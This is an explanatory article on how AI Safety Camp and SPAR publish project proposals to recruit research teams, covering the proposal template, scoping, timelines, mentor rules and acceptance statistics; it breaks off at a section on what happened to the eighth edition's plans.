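# Public project proposals for recruiting collaborators in AI Safety Camp and SPAR

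## Why do these programmes publish projects before they recruit teams?

AI Safety Camp (AISC) and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) are part-time, remote programmes in which small teams spend about three months on a project meant to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Many participants are new to the field of AI safety and fit the work around a degree or a job. Someone who wants to run a project writes a proposal setting out its purpose and the help it needs. The organisers vet the proposal and publish it, and applicants then choose which projects to apply to.

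At AISC the author of a proposal becomes the project lead (called the "research lead" before the 2026 edition), who picks the team and works in it. Everyone else who joins is a team member. In recent years AISC has run one numbered edition a year, from January to April. The ninth, in 2024, had 159 participants, which AI Safety Camp reported as its largest number so far. The home page of AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, which ran in early 2026, lists 27 public projects that share a concern about AI safety but otherwise have little in common. One lead wanted to start a YouTube channel of short videos about humans losing control of AI. Another planned to simulate a market in permits for large training runs, to see how it would hold up if AI companies misreported what they were doing.

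Linda Linsefors, who had helped to organise the first AI Safety Camp, ran the ninth edition with Remmelt Ellen and no other staff. Robert Kralisch had joined them by the following summer, when *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)* (Linsefors, Ellen and Kralisch, 2024) called for project leads for the tenth. For the eleventh, the camp planned to have two organisers again, with Ellen responsible for projects that aim to stop or pause AI development and Kralisch for conceptual and technical research. Linsefors was to stay on as an adviser, and has since gone back to research. The fundraiser for the twelfth edition, which Kralisch posted in March 2026, listed the same two people as contacts for the same areas. The camp hoped to hire a third organiser if donations went well past $126,000.

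Kairos runs SPAR, where mentors have the role that project leads have in AISC. A mentor proposes and supervises a project, and a mentee joins it. According to the site that carries SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, mentees get experience and guidance from a professional, while mentors get help with their own projects. Mentees commit to between 5 and 20 hours a week for three months, with an optional extension, and each round ends in a Demo Day that AI safety organisations attend. The projects SPAR offered in spring 2026 included one with Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on how to monitor chip production during an international halt to AI development. Another, with David Demitri Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute, was on a training method against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

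### From shared topics to project leads

AISC's first camp, on Gran Canaria in 2018, chose participants before projects. The organisers interviewed applicants, accepted 25 people (four of whom could not come) and asked them to write down which topics they would like to work on. Over a series of calls, the participants formed five teams around the most popular topics, and the teams then prepared online for about six weeks before they met. The original plan was for participants to bring proposals and for outside experts to refine them.

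Those first participants already knew the field fairly well. Later editions took in people who had spent less time considering which problems to work on, and teams now also had to find a question. At the fifth edition, in 2021, six teams had four months online to "discuss and decide on a concrete research proposal", as AI Safety Camp put it, and to carry it out. For senior help, the organisers mostly gave teams a list of willing mentors to approach once they had settled on a topic, and at most a few teams per camp found a suitable mentor.

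In 2022, for the sixth edition, the organisers reversed the order so that mentors proposed open problems and people applied to work on them. About three mentors were somewhat or very positive about the results, and another three were a little negative. At least half of the teams explored angles their mentors had not planned for. This is not a failure in research, but it suggests that a mentor who only checks in from outside the team can set its question without having much influence over the work that follows. For the seventh edition, a smaller, in-person one, the organisers intended to give about six "research spaces" to former participants and reviewers with some experience of running research, who would invite researchers to join them.

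The eighth edition, from 4 March to 18 June 2023, had all the parts of the present format. AI Safety Camp invited applicants to work with "an experienced research lead" and linked to a proposal for each project, along with the skills required. An organiser explained in a comment on the LessWrong announcement that each lead made the final decision on whom to accept, so anyone who wanted to join two projects would need both leads to accept them. AI Safety Camp later listed fourteen teams and their leads. This was most likely the first edition with project leads, since the sixth still had mentors and the organisers were calling the format new during the ninth.

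By then the organisers had also put the lead's role in writing. According to AI Safety Camp, the lead in the ninth edition was the person behind the proposal, tracked milestones, changed the plan if it failed, and did research alongside the rest of the team. The 2022 mentors did not have to do research themselves. Applications for the ninth edition opened to leads first and then to team members. The organisers told applicants to write for the lead of their favourite project, because the lead would read the application.

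### What the organisers wanted from the format

While they were raising money for the tenth edition, Linsefors and Ellen gave four reasons for working this way.

The organisers could guide more people by working directly with the project leads. Two organisers cannot coach 159 participants, but they can go through a plan with the leads of each of the 29 projects advertised in the ninth edition, and press them to think about what the project should and should not attempt. The leads then bring their own teammates up to speed.

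Publishing projects first also let the organisers hand much of the selection to project leads. Reviewing team applications used to be the most time-consuming part of running the camp, and reviewers were often unsure whether an applicant fitted a project that needed particular skills. A lead usually has a clear sense of whom they would want to work with for three months, so the organisers help leads write project-specific questions and leave the interviews to them. A central panel would probably struggle to rank applicants for projects as different as two in the eleventh edition. One, a model of the routes to a treaty pausing AI development, needed a modeller, a researcher and a writer. The other involved contacting hundreds of artists, teachers and religious leaders, and its lead mainly wanted people who would be comfortable doing that.

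Letting project leads select their teams did not make AISC especially hard to get into. It received 229 team applications for 2022, 219 for 2023 and 222 for 2024. If about thirty of the 159 participants in 2024 were leads, roughly three in five applicants found a place. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, relays an estimated acceptance rate closer to 20% for part-time remote programmes in general, but the two figures come from different years, and competition may have grown in between.

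Linsefors and Ellen's third reason was that senior mentors are scarce, and AISC did not want to compete with other programmes for their time. It looks instead for thoughtful people who might become well-known researchers later, so the bar for leading a research project is modest. A year of a PhD, an earlier programme of this kind, or an internship at an AI safety organisation is enough. SPAR does depend on senior mentors, so its reason for putting projects first is simpler. A mentor with a job in the field already has a research question and is looking for people to help with it.

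The last of the four was flexibility. People can work from their own time zone, alongside studies or a job, and find out whether the field suits them before giving anything up for it. This is a good argument for a part-time remote programme, but it has little to do with publishing projects first. AISC's fifth edition was also online, but its teams chose their topics together.

Publishing projects first also lets applicants judge which ones they believe in before they join. This reason was not among the four, but it is visible in how AISC presents its projects. Every proposal must include a theory of change, which sets out the steps by which the project's success would make the world safer from AI and the assumptions each step needs. One project in the eleventh edition set out to build tools that let social scientists test AI models without an engineer's help. Its theory was that easier tools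 would bring in more experts, which would lead to more mature tests, then better safety decisions, and finally lower risk. Someone who doubts that AI companies would act on better tests will not be persuaded by the later steps, however good the tools are. People in AI safety disagree deeply about such assumptions. Some think that aligning an AI with human wishes will be fairly easy, and others think that keeping a fully autonomous one safe is impossible. AISC requires only that a theory of change be plausible under some reasonable assumptions, and it urges readers to decide for themselves which projects they believe in.

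This format creates work for the organisers in the autumn, when they give individual feedback on every proposal they receive. After its ninth edition, AI Safety Camp called this feedback the biggest bottleneck in its system. The format has moved the heavy reviewing from several hundred applications to several dozen proposals, but the number of projects still depends on how many people there are to read the proposals. In its budget for the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp estimated that two organisers, each paid $30,500, could host 25 projects, and that a third would raise the number to 35.

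Time spent reading proposals also affects quality. In the ninth edition, Linsefors and Ellen, working as volunteers, rejected a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the rest. They said the programme could fail, among other ways, by not being selective enough. For what was evidently the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp reported that Kralisch accepted 19 of the 31 research proposals he evaluated, rejecting nearly two in five. Over the same period, the number of projects under Ellen doubled to 10.

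### One cycle, from September to April

Kralisch posted the call for project leads for the eleventh edition on 6 September 2025, and applications closed on 28 September. Leads could use someone else's idea if they understood it and credited its source. They could submit two proposals but lead only one project. They had to commit at least ten hours a week. AISC had no money for stipends when the call went out.

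Applicants then had three weeks to revise their proposals. AI Safety Camp guaranteed everyone who applied on time at least one call with an organiser, as well as written comments, and planned to ask former leads for more feedback. It promised to judge the revised proposal, due on 19 October, rather than the first draft, so an idea that was still rough at the end of September could succeed if its author improved it in time.

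The organisers had planned to publish the accepted proposals on 25 October and take team applications until 16 November, but both dates slipped by a week. The proposals went up on 1 November, and AI Safety Camp confirmed the new deadline of 23 November when it announced the projects. Applicants thus had about three weeks to read the 27 proposals. They could apply to particular projects or fill in one generic application for all of them, which suits people who care more about getting in than about the topic. The project leads' deadline stayed at 21 December, which gave them four weeks to read the applications, hold interviews and choose their teams.

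The opening weekend was on 10 and 11 January 2026, and the projects ran from 12 January to 19 April. Each team met once a week and otherwise set its own hours. Participants were expected to work at least ten hours a week, which comes to about 140 hours each over fourteen weeks. The ninth edition's minimum was five hours a week. The organisers tentatively scheduled the final presentations for 24 to 27 April, probably at an online conference. Some teams that work well together carry on afterwards, but the organisers advise against promising this at the start. Preparation, measured from the deadline for leads, took fifteen weeks, slightly longer than the projects themselves.

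Larkin, a third party, lists team applications for the twelfth edition as open from 13 to 29 November 2026, starting later than the year before and lasting about a week less. In its March fundraiser, AI Safety Camp gave neither a timetable nor a target number of projects, though it budgeted up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. The organisers also said they intended to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously during the application process. If the rest of the calendar follows the previous year's, the leads choose their teams in December 2026 and the work begins in January.

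## What must an AI Safety Camp proposal say, and how should it be scoped?

Organisers and applicants both read an AISC proposal, but AI Safety Camp's proposal template asks leads to write for the applicants. A lead who writes for the organisers will probably spend most of the space on why the problem matters, while applicants also want to know what they would be doing day to day.

The template lists Kralisch as a contact, so it dates from the tenth edition or later, but parts of it are older. It still uses the term "research lead" for the project lead, and its four example proposals all come from the ninth edition.

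### The parts of a proposal

The summary should be 50 to 200 words long. The organisers sometimes post it elsewhere with a link to the full document, so many people will read only the summary. Among the summaries published for AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition, Sean Herrington's uses fewer than 90 words to describe a problem (people disagree about AI risk because of assumptions they rarely state), a task (find the smallest set of assumptions that leads to human extinction) and a product (one or more posts on the forum LessWrong). Matt Farr's is well over the limit and doesn't explain what the team will do until more than halfway through. The organisers still published it, so they evidently don't enforce the word count.

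The next part, which the organisers call the "non-summary", should make up most of the document. It covers the project's motivation and rough steps. The lead also sets out the theory of change, including what has to be true of advanced AI or of human society for it to work. The questions about planning and scope also belong here.

Under "output", the lead describes what the project will produce, such as a paper, a code repository or a web tool, and how the team will share it. Applicants hoping to move into the field can also see from this what they will be able to show an employer in May.

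The section on risks covers only downside risk, the chance that the project makes the world worse, for example by spreading dangerous information or speeding up AI capabilities. The chance that a step turns out harder than expected is a planning problem and goes in the non-summary. If the worst realistic outcome is that the team achieves nothing, the lead can write that the project has no downside risk.

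Leads use the acknowledgements to credit anyone who contributed to the proposal and any writing that strongly influenced it. AISC lets people lead projects based on someone else's idea, so applicants can learn from this section where the idea came from and what to read before an interview.

The last part covers the team. Teams normally have three to five people, including the lead, but can be smaller or larger if the project calls for it. Leads describe their relevant background and commit to a number of hours a week. They can define roles if the project has natural ones. In its ninth edition, AI Safety Camp required every team to have a coordinator, who could also be the lead, to schedule meetings and check on progress. In the template, such support roles are optional, and the lead must step in if, say, the person in charge of scheduling fails to do it.

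For skills, the organisers suggest saying what every member needs as a minimum, what backgrounds the lead would love to have on the team even if they are hard to find, and what the project needs that the lead can't do. The last probably helps applicants most, because it shows them where the team would depend on them, but it also requires the lead to admit a gap in public. Dr Waku, who proposed the YouTube channel about loss of control, was open about how the work would divide. He wrote that choosing topics and writing scripts were the hard part and that he wanted everyone to try both, while he expected to pay an outside editor to cut the videos.

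The template has no questions about who will be an author of any paper or what the project will cost in computing or software, though applicants may care about both. Those who want to know will have to ask at the interview.

### Cutting a project down to size

The organisers advise on scope mostly by asking what the first step is, what could go wrong and what the team will do then, what is not part of the project, and what its most and least ambitious versions are.

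If a lead can name the first step, the team can start work in its first week. Otherwise, the team will probably spend its early meetings looking for a question, as teams did when AISC recruited people before projects. Konstantinos Krampis's eleventh-edition project, which looks for recurring patterns of computation inside language models, had an obvious first step. The team would use an existing public tool to automatically collect graphs of how a model reaches its answers. It would then simplify the graphs, search them for repeated patterns, and intervene on the model to check whether those patterns affect its behaviour.

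The patterns become evidence only after that final check. Because the check comes last, it is the step most likely to be cut short if the others overrun. So the least ambitious version of such a project should probably keep all four steps and cover fewer kinds of prompt.

Some projects include a backup plan. Ananthi Al Ramiah proposed to study how the public can influence the use of AI, first by drawing lessons from earlier movements such as the campaign for car safety, and then by running survey experiments on which messages work. If the surveys could not be run, the historical work could still produce a useful guide. Ihor Kendiukhov proposed to try new arrangements for keeping a capable but untrusted AI under control, and also suggested repeating an earlier experiment with models of different strengths. The repeat experiment would be worth publishing even if none of the new arrangements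 beat the old one.

For very ambitious projects, the organisers suggest making a smaller sub-goal the aim of the camp. Farr did this explicitly. His larger worry is that AI systems will come to run on designs that current methods cannot interpret, but his team would mainly develop one section of an existing position paper. Nell Watson, by contrast, proposed a complete standard that people and AI systems could use to communicate their values, combining a body of values, a compact code for safety rules and a layer of symbols. She described the three parts as modular, so one of them would have suited a single team. The full standard would still need other developers to adopt it, which can take years.

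Not every accepted project had a settled plan. Jonathan Kallay meant to start with scorecards that rate how well AI companies serve the public's interests, but left the plan for the participants to negotiate. He made this clear to applicants, and the only skill he required was the creativity to adapt to an ambiguous project. A team like this has to use some of its camp hours for scoping.

### How much work fits into fourteen weeks?

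The ninth edition of AI Safety Camp set a minimum of five hours a week, including meetings and messages. At that minimum, three members and a lead working ten hours a week would have 350 hours over fourteen weeks, or about nine weeks of one full-time job. The eleventh edition expected ten hours a week from everyone, which would give the same four people 560 hours.

| Team | Hours per week | Hours over 14 weeks | Full-time weeks (40 hours) |
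|---|---|---|---|
| Lead at 10 hours, three members at 5 | 25 | 350 | about 9 |
| Three people at 10 hours | 30 | 420 | 10.5 |
| Four people at 10 hours | 40 | 560 | 14 |
| Five people at 10 hours | 50 | 700 | 17.5 |

A good part of this time goes to things other than the main work. If four people working ten hours a week each meet for an hour every week, use the first two weeks to read and set up, and keep the last two for writing and preparing a presentation, they have ten weeks of 36 hours left. That is 360 hours, or nine full-time weeks for one person. If the lead works ten hours a week but the other three work five, the team has 210 hours, a little more than five full-time weeks.

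These hours are also spread across the camp, so an 80-hour job that one person has to do alone takes eight of the fourteen weeks, and adding teammates doesn't shorten it. Work that splits into parallel parts suits the format much better. Depending on outsiders is risky for a similar reason. Waiting six weeks for a university's ethics approval takes hardly any of the team's hours but nearly half of the camp.

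Projects also have little money. AI Safety Camp could not reimburse teams for cloud computing in its ninth edition, and it budgeted at most $1,000 per project for the twelfth. That is too little to train a large model unless the lead has other funding. Technical projects can avoid this expense by studying existing models. Yuqi Sun, for example, proposed to search for rare and dangerous behaviour in AI agents by changing their inputs, without modifying the models.

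AI coding tools let a team get more done in the same hours. Martin Leitgab, whose project measures language models' preferences, encouraged members to use the tools openly, as long as the code they handed in was robust and tested. The tools save less of the time that part-time colleagues need to understand a question and agree on what a result means.

A lead can also recruit more people. The project to let social scientists test AI models without an engineer's help listed eight roles, which at ten hours a week each come to 1,120 hours over the camp. The plan was correspondingly large. The team would work out standards for mature tests, compare current practice with them, build tools and persuade researchers to use them. One of the eight was a manager to coordinate the work. But the lead's measures of success included adoption by major AI companies, which depends on decisions outside the team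 and is unlikely to happen by April. A better target for the camp would have been the number of outside researchers who had managed to run a test with the tools.

### A published project against the template

Joel Christoph proposed simulating a market in computing permits, where companies would need permits for large training runs and a regulator would limit the number of permits. Christoph argued that most designs for these markets assume perfect monitoring and honest reporting. His team would build a simulation in which AI companies and cloud providers decide what to train, what to report and whether to obey the rules, knowing that an audit might catch them.

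The summary is about 150 words long, well within the limit, and includes a theory of change. Better market rules under realistic conditions would make limits on computing power easier to enforce, which would reduce the pressure to build larger systems unsafely. Christoph also stated the main assumption about society, that overseeing the most advanced AI will probably require caps or permits. If governments choose another approach, such as licensing companies, the project loses much of its value. The weakest step is from the simulation to a regulator's decision. A checklist for regulators is a sensible attempt to connect the two, but a regulator would still have to want one. The project could still be useful if no design worked under poor monitoring, because governments would then have a reason to improve monitoring before opening a market.

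The outputs are specific: reproducible code with dashboards, a short working paper and the checklist. All three depend on the simulation, so a delay there would delay them too.

The scope is harder to defend. The team would compare three ways of handing out permits: auctions, "grandfathering" (which usually means giving permits to existing companies according to their past use) and a mixture of the two. It would also study banking, where companies save permits for later, upper and lower limits on the price, and audits that start when some threshold is crossed. If each of these three features can be present or absent, there are 24 combinations, even before anyone varies how unreliable the monitoring is. Dividing 360 hours among them gives 15 hours each, and those hours must also cover building the simulation. People would still have to check the code and explain the results, even if a computer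 can run all 24 combinations quickly.

The summary does not rank these comparisons by priority. The least ambitious version might compare auctions with grandfathering at three levels of monitoring error and leave out banking and price limits. It would keep imperfect monitoring because that distinguishes the project from earlier designs. The team could add the other features if it finished the first comparison by, say, mid-March.

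On risk, Christoph promised a strict policy of no capabilities work. This answers the organisers' most common concern, but few people would expect a market simulation to make AI systems more capable. A likelier harm is that a model of how companies evade audits could show them which kinds of cheating are profitable, so the team should take some care over which results it publishes. The team might also recommend a flawed market with more confidence than a simple simulation justifies, so the working paper should state the model's limits plainly.

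The skills section follows the template closely. Everyone needs to be comfortable with probability, strategic interaction and Python. Christoph would also value experience in market design, public policy or auditing. He asks for help with engineering the code and editing the paper so that regulators can follow it. A policy editor with basic Python could tell from this that the project had a place for them.

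### How the organisers review a draft

Leads can submit an unfinished proposal. The organisers prefer that anyone with the link can comment on the document, so that they can show the draft to trusted advisers, but a lead who wants more control can share it with the organisers alone. In the eleventh edition, the organiser whose ideas best matched the lead's would help improve the proposal before the organisers judged the revised version. Late applicants to the ninth edition were not guaranteed this help, though the organisers told them that applying sooner would improve their chances.

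AI Safety Camp's call for its eleventh edition set out four criteria in almost the same wording as the call for the ninth. The organisers assess the theory of change by asking whether the lead can explain how the project would make the world safer if it succeeded. They look at the plan and whether a remote team could carry it out in three months. They also consider downside risk, and reject a project if they think it will advance capabilities more than safety. Finally, they ask whether the lead has the skills, commitment and time to follow through, since the camp will promote the project and does not want the lead to let the team down.

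The rule on capabilities compares two things that nobody can measure well in advance, so the organisers have to use their judgement. It also leaves out some harms a lead should consider. For example, a fast method for drawing dangerous behaviour out of an AI agent, like the one Sun proposed, would help safety testers but might also help attackers. The lead's section on risks is the place to explain how the team would handle that.

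Campaign leads must meet a higher bar than the modest one for research leads. Someone proposing a campaign to stop harmful AI development must already have overseen similar work, or submit a solid plan to recruit teammates who have. For example, the organisers say that helping tech workers build collective bargaining power calls for experience of doing that. A campaign deals with people outside the camp from early on, so an inexperienced lead could do more damage than one whose research team gets stuck.

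AI Safety Camp rejected nearly two in five research proposals for its eleventh edition. That was about twice the rejection rate in the ninth edition for projects outside the area of restricting AI. The camp may have raised its standard, or the proposals may have been weaker.

Kralisch both gave feedback on the research proposals and decided which to accept. An organiser who likes a proposal's general approach can probably give more useful comments on it, but is also more likely to share the lead's assumptions and so not question them. Advice from former leads and other outsiders reduces this risk, provided some of them disagree with the approach.

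The organisers have little time to give such advice. In AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024), Linsefors asked for volunteers to comment on proposals in particular research areas. The camp has also tightened its limits on submissions from each lead. For the ninth edition, people could still submit any number of proposals and lead up to two projects.

The closer review of research assumptions planned for the twelfth edition could reveal problems that the questions about scope don't, since a team can finish a well-planned project on time and still have worked from a false premise. A reviewer might ask Christoph, for example, why he expects governments to choose permits and what would change his mind. But each such conversation takes time that an organiser could have spent on another proposal.

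## How do SPAR's project postings work, and how do applicants choose among them?

SPAR has less time than AISC to work on proposals with their authors. For the spring 2026 round, mentors could apply until 5 December 2025. SPAR sent decisions ten days later and opened mentee applications on 17 December. It listed 137 projects, about five times as many as AISC's eleventh edition. AISC leads get three weeks just to revise a draft, and SPAR could hardly have offered that to so many mentors. It relies more on rules about what a project must look like and who may lead it.

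### What SPAR asks of projects and mentors

A SPAR project must have a clear theory of change for reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It also has to fit into three months, with each mentee working 5 to 20 hours a week and a team no larger than the mentor is comfortable supervising. The spring 2026 projects ran from 16 February to 16 May, so one mentee would have worked roughly 65 to 260 hours, and a team of four 260 to 1,040. Mentors therefore need to decide how much time to ask for before they can plan the work.

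SPAR began accepting biosecurity projects in the same round. A project's theory of change may concern other biological threats, as long as the work could also help against attacks that AI makes easier. Because everyone works remotely, SPAR typically turns down laboratory work. Katherine Stansifer of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio offered a computer-only project in which mentees would improve methods for finding virus-like sequences in genetic data and build a prototype for a pandemic warning system.

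SPAR seems to apply the requirement about catastrophic risk loosely. For example, Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London proposed using British university applications from 2020 to 2025 to test whether students are turning away from subjects that AI might automate. The answer would interest economists and universities, but it is only distantly related to preventing a catastrophe. SPAR's call for mentors had invited any project "related to ensuring transformative AI goes well", which is much broader than the formal criterion.

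Mentors typically need as much research experience as a late PhD student or a scholar from MATS, a selective in-person programme for AI safety researchers. Senior graduate students, postdocs, faculty members and professionals at AI labs can propose any project within SPAR's areas. Junior graduate students and MATS scholars must propose projects close to their current research. Anyone else must have credentials that clearly qualify them to lead their project, and SPAR accepts undergraduates as mentors only in exceptional circumstances.

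SPAR told mentors on its site for the spring 2025 round that it adjusted the bar for a proposal's rigour to their experience, presumably asking more of people with a shorter record. The rule on topics probably has a similar purpose. A mentor may spend only two hours a week on the project, and in that time has to notice if an experiment has gone wrong or if someone else has already answered the question. A professor can probably do this in several areas, but a new PhD student may manage it in only one, and mentees who have never done research are unlikely to catch what the student misses. The rule shuts out some good ideas from junior people who want to change fields, although they could look for a more senior partner, since SPAR lets mentors team up.

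Mentors don't need to work at a well-known organisation. Several in the spring 2026 list gave their affiliation as "independent". One of them, Georg Lange, had led a SPAR team that built AI agents to explain individual features inside language models, and wanted to extend the method to whole circuits.

### A posting, field by field

Each entry in the list has a title, the mentors' names and affiliations, a summary and topic tags. Joel Christoph, who proposed the simulated permit market at AISC, also posted a SPAR project on permits for the same spring, so readers can compare how he pitched similar work to the two programmes.

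Christoph mentors the SPAR project "Market-Based Compute Permits for Frontier AI Safety" with Jonas Kgomo of the Equiano Institute. Christoph lists the European University Institute and Harvard Kennedy School among his affiliations. Applicants can look up the mentors' publications by name. They also use the names and affiliations to judge prestige, which affects how many people apply.

The summary is 56 words long, about a third as long as the one Christoph wrote for AISC. The first sentence states the goal of designing permit schemes that make powerful AI systems easier to govern and audit. The rest describes the mentees' work, which is to survey existing proposals, build simple economic and game-theoretic models, and help write a short working paper or policy brief. Christoph promises them co-authorship, which AISC's template doesn't mention. The tags are compute governance, economics of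 AI and international governance, so someone browsing for any of these would find the project.

The AISC summary listed the kinds of auction, price limit and audit that the team would compare. In the SPAR posting, Christoph and Kgomo leave the designs open, perhaps because the survey is meant to produce them. This makes the project easier to fit into three months, but applicants know less about the question they would be answering.

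SPAR requires a theory of change from every mentor, but the project list has no separate field for one, and a summary of this length has little room for it. Some mentors attach a longer proposal, as Abhay Sheshadri and Arjun Khandelwal did for their project on auditing AI models for hidden misalignment. Otherwise applicants may have to infer the theory of change, whereas AISC's published proposals state it. Drawing on experience as an applicant, Garg writes in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) that reading projects one after another shows what senior researchers are pursuing and sometimes allows "an educated guess" at their theory of change.

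Mentors also differ in how much they explain. Rick Goldstein used one sentence to announce a study of single-layer neural networks. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts offered data from four surveys of AI experts and asked mentees to explore it and publish what they found. This project would suit someone with their own ideas about what to look for, but might leave a beginner stuck.

### How mentors and mentees find each other

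Applicants answer general questions, then questions set by the mentor of each project they choose. SPAR's *Advice for applying* suggests searching the projects for skills such as "PyTorch" (a software library for machine learning) or "law", because mentors often want something very specific and will turn down brilliant people who lack it. SPAR doesn't require research experience, though, and many mentees have none.

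SPAR applicants know the project from the start. At MATS, according to yeedrag (2025) in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, people apply to a mentor's "stream" and may not settle on a project until the mentor has accepted them. yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS, 13 of them on questions for particular streams. SPAR applicants also have to write new answers for every mentor they approach.

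The mentor alone decides whom to accept. SPAR promotes the project, handles the administration, and can help screen applicants if the mentor wants. For the spring 2025 round, the organisers gave mentors a table of their applicants early in the application period and let them start interviewing immediately. Mentors still review applications as they arrive, and SPAR warned applicants for spring 2026 that popular projects would fill up fast. Applicants who take the full four weeks to apply may therefore find no places left.

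A mentor may also accept no applicants. When Kairos took over the programme in late 2024, SPAR told prospective mentors that a proposal didn't commit them to anything until they accepted a mentee. A busy researcher can therefore post a project and see who applies before committing to it, which has probably helped the list grow. SPAR had 46 projects in spring 2025 and more than 80 that fall. But applicants can spend hours applying to a project that never runs, and the number of published projects is only an upper limit on the number that go ahead.

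### Does it help to apply to more projects?

In fall 2025 the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. Kairos counted 309 mentees on 80 projects in that round, or just under four per project. If the most popular project took four people, fewer than 2% of its applicants were accepted. The mentor with five applications could have accepted nearly all of them, or found that none had the right skills.

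SPAR also published the share of applicants whom at least one mentor accepted, grouped by how many projects they applied to. The last column below is a rough estimate of the chance that a single application succeeded. It uses the midpoint of each group as the number of applications, *n*, and assumes each application succeeds independently with the same probability, *p*. The chance of at least one acceptance is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and solving for *p* gives the estimate.

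| Projects applied to | Accepted by at least one mentor | Midpoint | Implied chance per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 1.5 | about 9% |
| 3–5 | 20% | 4 | about 5.5% |
| 6–10 | 33% | 8 | about 5% |

If people who sent eight applications had kept the 9% chance on each, about 52% of them would have found a place, but only 33% did. One likely reason is that people apply first to the projects that suit them best, so the eighth is a weaker match. They may also spend less time on each application.

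The fall in the last column depends partly on the assumptions. If everyone in the lowest group sent two applications and everyone in the highest sent six, the implied chances per application are nearly the same, at 6.7% and 6.5%. One person's applications also aren't independent, because a strong candidate has a better chance with every mentor. Suppose 40% of applicants had a one-in-five chance with each mentor and the rest had no chance at all. At the same midpoints, about 11%, 24% and 33% would get in. That is close to SPAR's figures, even though each person's chance in this example is the same for every application they send.

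SPAR uses the figures to encourage people to apply widely. An extra application of the same quality can only help, but the figures don't show by how much. People who apply to eight projects may be more determined, have more time, or have skills that more mentors want, and any of these would raise their acceptance rate even if they had applied to only two. The figures can also understate the benefit of applying more, because mentors make some decisions early and a person who quickly gets a place has no reason to keep applying. To measure the benefit, SPAR would have to compare applicants of similar strength who sent different numbers of applications, or encourage a random group to send more.

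Applying to more projects can help one applicant, but it wouldn't help if everyone did it. If all applicants doubled their applications, mentors would have twice as much to read, while the number of places would stay about the same. The extra applications would fill more places only at projects that would otherwise have too few applicants.

SPAR tries to steer people towards projects with fewer applicants by giving them a "Fewer applications" badge, which applicants can use as a filter. Without the badge, applicants can see which mentors are well known but not how many people have applied to work with them. The badge becomes less useful as more people apply to the projects that have it, and SPAR warns that these places can fill up quickly too. It also doesn't show how many people the mentor wants or how good the other applicants are. For example, a project that needs someone who knows both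 radio engineering and language models may have five applicants because hardly anyone else would qualify.

Applicants now probably face worse odds than the fall 2025 figures suggest, unless the number of places has grown as fast as the number of applications. Kairos reported that SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, apparently the one for fall 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It said that strong applications had also increased, but more slowly than weaker ones. If there were as many projects as in the spring, each got at least 44 applications on average. Kairos has had to automate much of its screening.

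### SPAR compared with AISC

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, groups SPAR and AISC as programmes for people doing their first mentored research. For an applicant at that stage, the two differ mainly in what the person in charge contributes to the project.

| | SPAR | AISC |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's usual experience | Late PhD student, MATS scholar or above | A year of a PhD, an earlier programme or an internship is enough for research |
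| Leader's time | 2–10 hours a week | At least 10 hours a week |
| Other participants' time | 5–20 hours a week | At least 10 hours a week |
| Who does the research | Mentees, supervised by the mentor | The project lead and the team |
| Money for project expenses | Grants of up to $30,000 | Up to $1,000 budgeted for the twelfth edition |
| Projects published for early 2026 | 137 | 27 |

A SPAR mentor spends 2 to 10 hours a week on a project, or 26 to 130 hours over 13 weeks. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed the same weekly range for mentors in fall 2026. An AISC lead spends at least 140 hours over 14 weeks, so any lead should put in more time than a mentor who keeps to SPAR's range.

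On its earlier site, SPAR expected mentors to meet the whole team weekly and each mentee every week or two. With four mentees, a one-hour team meeting each week and a half-hour conversation with each person every two weeks would use up a two-hour weekly commitment, leaving no time to read the mentees' work. SPAR requires mentees to write regular reports, which should show when a team is stuck, but someone has to find time to read them.

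Mentors can also run several projects if they have the capacity, while AISC allows each lead only one. Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, posted at least four for spring 2026, all on biosecurity. Running all four would take Franz at least eight hours a week. An applicant to one of several projects posted by the same mentor could reasonably ask at the interview how many the mentor expects to run.

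A SPAR grant can pay for computing and access to commercial AI models, so the money matters much more for technical work than for projects that consist mainly of reading and interviews.

Some people lead projects in both programmes. Besides Christoph, Ihor Kendiukhov appears in both lists for early 2026, with the AI control project at AISC and a SPAR project on how safety research can accidentally speed up AI capabilities. The two programmes overlapped for nine weeks that spring, when anyone leading a project in each would have had to commit at least twelve hours a week in total, most of it to the AISC team.

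## Does recruiting through public proposals work?

It makes sense to ask separately whether proposals attract suitable people, whether teams finish what their leads proposed, and whether participants go on to do useful work, because one can happen without the others. A proposal can attract a capable team that then spends the camp on a different question, and a team can deliver what its lead promised without any member working on AI safety again. Nearly all the evidence comes from the organisers, their alumni or evaluators they paid, and hardly any of it compares public proposals with another way of recruiting.

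### Do proposals attract suitable people?

Public proposals attract enough people. AI Safety Camp (AISC) advertised 29 projects for its ninth edition, and the organisers counted 130 participants on 26 of them, so at most three projects failed to find a team. For the tenth edition, AISC received 405 applications for 32 projects, or nearly 13 per project. The total was 65% higher than the year before.

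Participants are not spread evenly across projects. In its results for the tenth edition, AI Safety Camp (2025) lists 23 people on a project about interpreting models that process numerical data, and two on a street campaign against AI companies in San Francisco. The proposal template suggests three to five people. A part-time lead can hardly work closely with 22 others, even if each of them fits the project well.

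It is harder to tell whether the people are suitable. Linsefors wrote in 2024 that project leads had been very happy with the arrangement, but she was raising money at the time. Chris Leong, who led a tenth-edition project on AI systems that give wise advice, said his team members had ideas he would never have considered and found valuable reading he would otherwise have missed. He also said the weekly meetings made him finish work he would have put off. Leong's praise is more credible because he also criticised the camp. But he was commenting on a fundraiser, and leads whose teams had failed had less reason to comment.

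### What happened to the plans

The eighth edition of AI Safety Camp was probably the first with project leads. AI Safety Camp (2023) published summaries by the edition's teams, and some of those teams had changed direction.

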